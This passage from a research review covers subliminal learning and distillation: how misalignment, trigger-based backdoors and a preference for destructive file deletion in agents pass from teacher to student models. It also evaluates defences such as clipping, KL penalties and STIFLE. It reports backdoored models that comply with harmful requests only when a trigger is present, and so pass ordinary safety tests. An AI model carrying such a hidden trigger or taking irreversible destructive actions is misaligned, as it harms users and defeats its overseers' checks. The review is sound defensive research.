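The filter probably fails because it checks the text, while the teacher influences the student through its scores. Suppose the student answers a question about chest pain with "See a doctor today". The rollout passes the filter because it is good advice. But a teacher that usually dismisses symptoms gives "See" a low probability, so the update makes the student less likely to begin that way and pushes it towards bad advice.

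In another experiment, Askin and colleagues varied the teacher and the training text separately, and found that the choice of teacher affected the student's misalignment far more than which model had written the text. They used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one made with medical tutoring and the other with sports summaries. When the tutoring model supplied the probabilities, the student gave misaligned answers 52.8 per cent of the time after training on that model's own text and 51.7 per cent after training on the summary model's text. When the summary model supplied the probabilities, the figures were 16.4 per cent on its own text and 12.8 per cent on the tutoring model's.

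A student can pick up some misalignment from a misaligned teacher even when the training text is correct mathematics. When the teacher supplied full distributions on the reference solutions to the mathematics problems, the student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 21.8 per cent. The text itself can't explain the rise, because training with an aligned teacher reduced misalignment on every kind of data tested.

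All these models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Askin and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, and Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they updated all the weights, so the mathematics result may not hold for full training. The result on everyday requests seems more likely to hold, because the teacher's scores can directly reflect the unwanted behaviour when a question is about chest pain, for example.

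### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Luo and colleagues took teachers that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and distilled them on-policy into clean Qwen2.5 students, using 1,000 ordinary prompts plus a small number containing the trigger. They measured how often each student complied with harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

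When teacher and student were the same size and the added prompts amounted to 3 per cent, the 3-billion-parameter student complied with about 67 per cent of triggered requests and the 7-billion-parameter student with about 50 per cent. Without the trigger, both complied less than 5 per cent of the time, a lower rate than before training, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement.

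Transfer from a larger teacher to a smaller student took more triggered prompts:

| Triggered prompts | 3B teacher, 1.5B student | 7B teacher, 3B student |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 5% | About 20% | Not given |
| 10% | About 98% | About 52% |

These models differ in size, so they can't share starting parameters. Evidently, the behaviour can pass to the student without shared parameters when the training prompts bring it out and the teacher can score it directly.

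The low rates partly reflected short training. With only ten triggered prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of its own size showed almost no sign of the backdoor after eight passes through the data. After sixteen, it complied with about 67 per cent of triggered requests. A developer who tested early might wrongly conclude that nothing had transferred. But for the students with larger teachers, ten triggered prompts had almost no effect even after sixteen passes.

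Top-k scoring made the backdoor appear sooner. In the same-size run with ten triggered prompts, compliance exceeded 40 per cent after twelve passes when the loss used the student's 4 or 16 most likely tokens, but stayed near zero when the loss used only the sampled token. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because a token gets direct feedback from the teacher only if the loss includes it. A student that would normally refuse rarely samples the first word of a harmful answer, but that word may still be among its most likely tokens.

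These experiments resemble ordinary distillation of a behaviour that the developer doesn't know about. They don't show subliminal learning, because the students trained on prompts containing the trigger.

### Unsafe habits in agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on files and accounts. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to prefer deletion over reversible actions such as archiving a file. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned anything destructive. They fine-tuned a student on the remaining plans, so this was off-policy distillation.

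Two controls help separate the habit from side effects of training. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the biased teacher's tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the single-turn test, the student chose an action without carrying it out, while in the multi-turn test it could investigate before acting in a simulated environment.

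| Student | Destructive first choice, single turn | Destructive first choice, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| From random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| From reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| From deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Some of the single-turn effect comes from the teachers' planning style rather than the deletion habit. The teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and students that learned this style sometimes picked a destructive action without investigating. In the multi-turn test, the two controls fell back to near the untrained rate, but the deletion teacher's student stayed higher.

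The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with different random seeds gave single-turn rates of 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent. When a language model checked the filtered plans, it found only one to remove, a database command that the keyword filter had missed. Removing that plan raised the lowest of the three rates from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent, although one would expect it to lower the rate.

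The filter may have passed information to the student. It discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the deletion teacher's plans, so the remaining tasks were an unusual selection. A student might learn from which tasks are missing, even though every remaining plan is harmless. Heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred with larger models whose plans mostly passed the filter.

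Students did no worse than the untrained model on one standard test of knowledge and reasoning, and came within three points of that model's score on two others. They also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. The habit appeared mainly when the task left the choice open, a situation many routine tests wouldn't cover.

The deletion habit also seemed to pass from a Llama teacher to Qwen students, whose destructive rate averaged 25.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for the untrained Qwen model. This conflicts with the idea that the teacher and student must share a starting point, but the evidence is weak because one of the three runs fell well below the baseline and the controls used only Llama students.

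### Which complex traits transfer

A liking for owls is a simple trait that a single instruction can produce. More worrying traits, such as cheating only when nobody is checking, depend on circumstances and may require skill. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four artificial stand-ins for such traits. For each one, they took a teacher with the trait and trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's filtered answers to unrelated prompts.

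| Trait | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a random neural network (share of variation explained) | 0.27 for a linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters in a list of words | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French after a female name | 0% after a male name | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheating against a chess program | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

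The first task is especially demanding because the random network couldn't have appeared in a language model's pre-training data. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the network's mapping. The student learned part of it by training on word lists and answers to general instructions, with all digits removed.

Conditional traits can transfer from unrelated data, but not reliably. Every student fell well short of its teacher, and success depended on details of the training. Letter counting reached only 44.1 per cent when the adapters covered all the model's linear layers instead of just its attention layers. The French backdoor ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent across three runs. Letter counting also didn't pass from a Qwen teacher to a model from another family. Dang and colleagues found no transfer of a deletion habit that depended on a trigger phrase, though their teacher had learned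 it only weakly.

These results also complicate the steering-vector explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and it matched the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs halfway between those used in training, the vector explained only 0.11 of the variation, compared with 0.29 for the student. The student had learned something more general than one fixed vector could represent.

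Testing only for the teacher's exact trait may also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that when a teacher was told to like emerald, the student's probability of naming green rose by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 tests, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. Many of these traits belonged to the same group as the teacher's, such as similar colours or cities in the same region.

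### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Unwanted behaviour can also be an error that nobody planted. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured how often students copy their teacher's errors. They trained more than 4,000 small networks for images, audio and text. Most students had the same architecture and starting parameters as their teacher and learned from a mixture of correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

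One distillation study measured how often each student's predictions agreed with its teacher's, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong, and subtracted the agreement of a control network trained without that teacher. Distillation often added little agreement beyond the controls. Where it added a substantial amount, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's mistakes than on its correct answers. This difference grew as the teacher's probabilities received more weight relative to the labels.

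Part of this imbalance probably arises because an accurate control already agrees with the teacher on most of the inputs the teacher gets right. If that agreement is 97 per cent, distillation can add at most three points, whereas if the control shares only 40 per cent of the teacher's mistakes, agreement on those mistakes can rise by up to 60 points. The student still ends up with errors it wouldn't otherwise have made, but the result doesn't show that errors are inherently easier to learn than correct answers.

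### Whether more feedback means more transfer

Several results suggest that richer feedback passes on more unwanted behaviour. In the random-network experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained two students on the same text with the same settings. The student that matched the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 0.38 of the variation, while the student that imitated only the sampled tokens explained none. In Askin and colleagues' comparison on everyday requests, replacing the teacher's tokens with its full distributions raised the share of misaligned answers from 57.6 to 71.5 per cent.

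The French backdoor results show the same pattern, but the comparison is weaker. A student trained on sampled tokens used 50 times as much data and reached at most 17.0 per cent. It also had a different teacher and a different kind of adapter, so the 50-fold difference in data can't be attributed to the feedback alone.

Some of the extra transfer from full distributions isn't subliminal, because the teacher's top candidates for a word can reveal a preference that the word in the text doesn't. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) distilled a preference for bears on-policy into a model with 160 million parameters, using the teacher's most likely tokens at each position. Words related to bears appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's, even though the text needn't mention animals. Excluding animal words from the loss sharply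 reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it.

Askin and colleagues' mathematics results are evidence that more feedback does not always mean more transfer. All three students trained on mathematics were much less misaligned than those trained on everyday requests, even though each pass through the data used 7,500 examples rather than 1,200. On-policy distillation produced slightly less misalignment than fine-tuning. But another table in the paper gives 28.0 per cent instead of 31.8 for what appears to be the same full-distribution setting, so the differences between methods on mathematics may be mostly noise.

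Changing the prompts from everyday requests to mathematics lowered the rate by 32 to 43 points, while the choice of method changed it by at most 14. The rate seems to depend mostly on whether the prompts lead to text where the teacher's unwanted behaviour affects its scores. A long mathematical solution may contain thousands of scored tokens, but few of them involve a choice between safe and dangerous advice.

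Using more candidate tokens per position doesn't always increase backdoor transfer. In one of Luo and colleagues' runs with a larger teacher, the backdoor reached about 85 per cent with the student's 4 most likely tokens and about 70 per cent with 16.

These comparisons also don't test the effect of how often feedback arrives, because all the methods train the student at every token. The methods differ in how much information the teacher provides at each position and, for on-policy distillation, in who wrote the text. Askin and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation transferred more than fine-tuning because the teacher corrected text the student was likely to write. If so, the advantage came from the source of the text, not from denser feedback.

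Sparse feedback can pass on traits too. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden preference gave each of the student's answers a single score, based on the probability the judge assigned to it. Training with GRPO on those scores passed the preference to the student. As with number sequences, the paper reports no detectable transfer when a judge with the same preference was built on another model.

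*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reduced the feedback further, to a choice between two of the student's own answers. A biased judge still passed its trait to the student through these choices. The effect was weaker when the judge stated its choice in words than when the experiment derived the choice from the judge's internal probabilities.

The earlier bit count doesn't rule this out. Three passes over 1,200 prompts, with one pass-or-fail grade per rollout, would give at most 3,600 bits, which may be plenty for learning a trait that one direction in the activations can mostly reproduce.

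None of the experiments above isolates the effect of how often the teacher gives feedback. An experiment that did would train two copies of the same student on the same prompts with the same misaligned teacher. One copy would get a score for every token, and the other a single grade for each rollout. That grade could be the average of the token scores, as in Hübotter and colleagues' method. Training should stop when each copy reaches the same level of skill on the intended task, because a dense signal may teach both wanted and unwanted behaviour faster.

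Even that experiment wouldn't match the choice most developers face in mathematics or code, where the outcome reward comes from a known answer or a set of tests. Such a grader has no opinions or preferences to pass on, so replacing it with a teacher model introduces a new source of unwanted traits, whether the teacher scores every token or only the finished answer.

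## Ways to limit unwanted transfer

A developer can try to stop a teacher's unwanted behaviour from reaching the student by changing the training text, the token scores, the way the student's weights are updated, or the teacher itself. Researchers have tried some of these defences under on-policy distillation. So far, they have tested the two most promising ones only in fine-tuning on teacher-written text, so it is uncertain how well those two would work under on-policy distillation.

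### Filtering text and choosing prompts

An experiment by Askin and colleagues showed that removing misaligned rollouts does little to limit unwanted transfer, because the teacher's influence comes through its scores. With the filter, 39.6 per cent of Llama's answers were misaligned, compared with 39.3 per cent without it. The corresponding figures were 37.6 and 36.8 per cent for Qwen, and 33.8 and 34.4 per cent for OLMo. A lenient filter can't explain this, because the filter kept only rollouts that the judge scored above 60 out of 100 for alignment, while the final test counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30.

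Having an aligned model write the training text doesn't help much either. Askin and colleagues had the original, aligned student write all the text once, then trained it on a misaligned teacher's full distributions over that text. The student became about as misaligned as it did with the teacher's own text.

The choice of prompts matters more. Students trained on mathematics picked up much less misalignment than those trained on everyday requests, probably because mathematics leaves less room for the behaviour to show. Askin and colleagues measured this by having a language model rate how easily each prompt could be given a harmful answer that still made sense. An open question about a risky investment rates high, and a request to summarise a mathematical passage rates low. Models fine-tuned on harmful answers misbehaved more on prompts with higher ratings. But those were test prompts, so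 it is only a guess that the ratings would also identify safer prompts for distillation.

This defence suits narrow skills. For example, when a developer merges specialists, the mathematics teacher never scores medical advice. But a student cannot learn to give good medical advice from algebra problems, so the defence is least useful in areas such as medicine, where bad advice would do the most harm.

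### Masking and clipping token scores

Suppose two teachers, one that prefers owls and one that prefers cats, continue the same sequence of numbers. They will mostly produce the same next number, but differ at a few positions. Schrodi and colleagues call the tokens at these positions divergence tokens, and found that subliminal learning depends on them. Leaving them out of the loss should therefore prevent much of the trait from transferring while keeping most of the training signal.

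These tokens are hard to find. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* points out that masking requires knowing the trait, because the developer has to know what the comparison teacher should do differently. The same applies to removing a known steering vector and to inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompts an instruction that produces the trait. A developer could mask every token where the teacher and student disagree, but the student also learns most of the skill from those tokens. A developer who had a second teacher with the same skill but without the bad trait could distil from that teacher instead.

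Clipping needs no knowledge of the trait. Luo and colleagues tested it on backdoors under on-policy distillation, in a method they call Lazy Defense. It limits every token's score to a fixed range:

$$\tilde A_t = \max\big(-\tau,\ \min(A_t, \tau)\big)$$

The table shows how often students complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Top 16 tokens | Sampled token | Sampled token, clipped |
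|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B to 1.5B | 3% | 16 | 80.9% | 20.5% | 0.8% |
| 3B to 1.5B | 5% | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |
| 3B to 3B | 3% | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3B to 3B | 5% | 12 | 67.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% |
| 7B to 3B | 5% | 14 | 66.6% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 7B to 7B | 5% | 8 | 82.7% | 6.0% | 7.2% |

Even the differences that look large mostly reflect a delay in transfer. In the second row, the top-16 run reached 20.1 per cent after eight passes, the unclipped sampled-token run 18.6 per cent after 12, and the clipped run 20.2 per cent after 16. Each change therefore delayed transfer by about four passes. In the fourth row, clipping no longer helped by the end.

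Clipping would be expected to delay the backdoor, because it keeps the sign of every score. If the teacher gives a refusal after the trigger a very low probability, the clipped score still makes the refusal less likely, but by a smaller amount per update. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the backdoor, so they can't stop training just before it appears.

The clipped students in these runs still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger, complying with at most 3.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how clipping affected other skills. If clipping slows the learning of a wanted skill as much as it slows the backdoor, a developer who trains longer to make up for it gains no protection from clipping.

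### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Another approach penalises the student for moving away from its original behaviour. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning and call the result liminal training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{fine-tuning loss} + \lambda(t)\sum_k \text{KL}\big(S_0 \,\|\, S\big)_k$$

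Here $S_0$ is the student before training, and the sum runs over the tokens of the teacher's text. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes and then falls steadily to zero.

The researchers tested five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A teacher told to love a certain animal wrote number sequences or solutions to grade-school maths problems, and they removed any that mentioned the animal. The trait columns below show the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names that animal as its favourite.

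| Training | Trait, from numbers | Trait, from mathematics | Gain in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, teacher without the trait | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Ordinary, teacher with the trait | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Liminal, teacher with the trait | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed about three-quarters of the trait learned from mathematics and lowered accuracy by less than a point. The results varied a lot between models. The trait rose most in Gemma 3, and the penalty cut that rise from 13.3 points to 4.1 with no loss in mathematics. In Llama 3, the trait rose by less than a point without the penalty, and adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 7.3 points.

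The trait figures are averages over checkpoints during training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also score well. The penalty might do this because it is strongest at the start. However, in the trajectories Yanagisawa and colleagues plot for the smallest Qwen model, the trait stays closer to the control's level.

The researchers also tried a trait that was visible in the text. A teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and they then tested the student with questions in English. The share of French answers is again averaged over training.

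| Penalty | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Applying the penalty early preserved most of the skill, while applying it late suppressed the French less and reduced accuracy more. In the animal experiments, early stopping didn't prevent the trait, and rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers worked less consistently than the penalty.

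It isn't clear that this would work in on-policy distillation. Suppose the developer adds a constant reverse-KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the usual objective. The best student is then a compromise between the teacher and the original:

$$\log S = \frac{\log T + \lambda \log S_0}{1+\lambda} + \text{constant}$$

If the teacher has raised the probability of a useful token from 0.10 to 0.40, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ holds the student at 0.21 (treating all other tokens as one alternative). The penalty has the same effect on a dangerous token with the same probabilities, so it can't distinguish useful skills from unwanted traits. If the penalty fades to zero, the teacher becomes the final target, and any protection has to come from the path the student takes during training. The fine-tuning results suggest that this path can matter, but in those experiments the student learned from a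 fixed set of texts, whereas an on-policy teacher keeps scoring whatever the student writes next.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to pass on misalignment but couldn't do so reliably, so their results don't show whether the penalty would stop it.

### Finding a trait nobody has named

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* addresses the harder problem of a trait the developer doesn't know about. Its method, STIFLE, assumes that when one teacher writes text for many tasks, its hidden trait changes the student's weights by a similar amount each time, while the changes that teach skills vary from task to task.

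The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each task and records the change in weights, $\Delta_j$. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $C$ is the covariance of the changes across tasks, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u \propto C^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

For uncorrelated directions, this means dividing the average change along each direction by the variance of that change. Suppose four runs move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a skill's direction. The average changes are 1 and 5, so the average points mostly along the skill's direction. The variances are 0.01 and 9. Dividing by them gives 100 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait's direction.

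The developer can then subtract some or all of that direction from a student's weight change:

$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, teachers with animal preferences, and ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries. For each task, the researchers estimated the direction from the other nine. For some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the subtraction removed the preference without harming task performance.

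Subtracting far too much, with $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, made the model name the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A developer who didn't know which trait to look for could use this to identify it, write a test for it, and then choose the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model passes.

This is the only defence here that can reveal what an unknown trait is. However, it returns a direction even when there is no trait, and it needs a separate fine-tuning run for each task. The trait tested was also unusually consistent, because the same instruction produced the preference in every task. The paper leaves conditional traits, such as backdoors, to future work.

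On-policy distillation might also break STIFLE's assumption that unwanted traits are more consistent across tasks than useful ones. The overlap between token scores suggests that much of what a teacher passes on is a general way of working. A useful habit such as checking one's work could therefore be as consistent across tasks as a love of owls, and STIFLE might remove it. With several specialist teachers, STIFLE could also miss an unwanted trait that only one of them has, because the trait would affect only that specialist's tasks.

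### Choosing a different teacher

Since subliminal learning seems to depend on shared starting parameters, a teacher from another model family should pass on fewer hidden traits. This protection is strongest when the prompts are unrelated to the trait, and much weaker when the teacher can score the behaviour directly, as with the backdoors that passed between Qwen models of different sizes.

It also conflicts with saving compute, because a further-trained copy of the student takes the least compute to learn from but is also the teacher most likely to pass on hidden traits.

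In self-distillation, if the teacher is the current student given extra text, the two have the same parameters and differ only because of that text, which a person can inspect. The model may still react to the text in unintended ways, and it will keep any bad traits it already has.

### Safe teachers

The same channel can carry good behaviour. Askin and colleagues took students that they had made misaligned and trained them with the original, aligned model as the teacher. Fine-tuning, full-distribution matching and on-policy distillation all brought misalignment close to the original model's level. The exact figures they give are for full-distribution matching on fixed text:

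| Student | Before | After, on everyday requests | After, on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The last column is striking because the text was a sample of the same answers that had made the student misaligned. The aligned teacher gave those answers low probabilities, and the student learned from the probabilities. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports 6.7 per cent for the original Llama model on a partly different set of tests.

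Misaligned teachers had moved their students only part of the way toward misalignment, whereas the aligned teacher moved them all the way back. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, traits acquired in pre-training may be harder to remove. Developers will also want the student to keep its new skills. In the Thinking Machines experiment with internal documents, distilling from an earlier checkpoint restored instruction following without harming the new knowledge, which is encouraging but only one case.

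*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation to teach a model a written safety policy, which is given as extra text only to the teacher. A strong language model generates requests that would violate the policy, and the method keeps those where the policy changes the model's behaviour most. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. XSTest checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, and higher scores are better.

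| | Harmful answers, four tests | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The student became much safer than the model with the policy in its prompt, which is essentially the student's teacher. This may be because training concentrated on requests where the policy mattered, while a cleverly worded attack can override a policy in the prompt. The main drawback was a 5.6-point drop on XSTest, which means the student refused more harmless requests than before.

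Further fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher that had learned safety during pre-training could pass on more durable safety to a student. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters. The student wrote responses to safety-related prompts, the teacher scored them, and a second loss on ordinary instruction data preserved the student's general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on grade-school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

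| Student's safety training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy, from a safety-post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Off-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Only the last combination lasted well. Off-policy distillation also used forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of off-policy training. The student also avoided its teacher's weakness in general ability, on which the teacher got only 27.4 per cent after the same post-training. The teacher had scored only safety-related prompts, which fits the finding that prompts control how much of a teacher's behaviour transfers.

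The effect was weaker for students from another model family. After the mathematics fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama student complied with 11.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 18.7 per cent if given ordinary safety training instead. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the figures were 11.9 and 16.7 per cent. The 1.7-billion-parameter student lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

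### Checking the teacher

These experiments suggest that developers who use a dense teacher signal need to check the teacher as well as the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the rollouts, so reading them mostly shows how the student already behaves. Checking the teacher is more direct, but it can still miss a great deal.

Backdoors are the clearest example. Without the trigger, a single word at the end of the prompt, Luo and colleagues' two backdoored teachers complied with 4.4 and 1.1 per cent of harmful requests. The ordinary models they were built from complied with 33.0 and 16.5 per cent, so the backdoored versions would have scored as safer on a standard safety test. With the trigger, the backdoored teachers complied with 87.8 and 94.4 per cent.

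A test can also miss misalignment if it uses the wrong kind of task. Askin and colleagues trained one student with a teacher that had become misaligned through bad medical advice. The student gave misaligned answers to 87.5 per cent of requests for medical advice and 28.0 per cent of requests for finance tutoring, but only 4.5 per cent of requests for sports summaries. Changing the task in a test is more informative than changing the subject. Among OLMo students trained on-policy, average misalignment ranged from 18.4 to 54.5 per cent depending on the task used to corrupt the teacher, but only from 35.3 to 38.0 per cent depending on the subject.

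Even the wording of the test affects how much transfer it detects. In the STIFLE experiments, students trained on step-by-step reasoning showed little of their animal preference when asked about it directly, but showed more when the researchers added a request for reasoning like the one in the training prompts.

Good answers from the teacher don't guarantee good scores, either, as the repetition loops showed. A developer could test the scores directly by having the teacher and the original model each score a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, then looking for requests where the teacher has shifted towards the unsafe one. This needs only the forward pass that training already uses, and it could detect a shift too small to change what the teacher usually writes. It would still miss a trigger that nobody thought to include in the test requests. Developers who trained the teacher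 themselves can search its training data for triggers, but this is rarely possible with a model somebody else has released.
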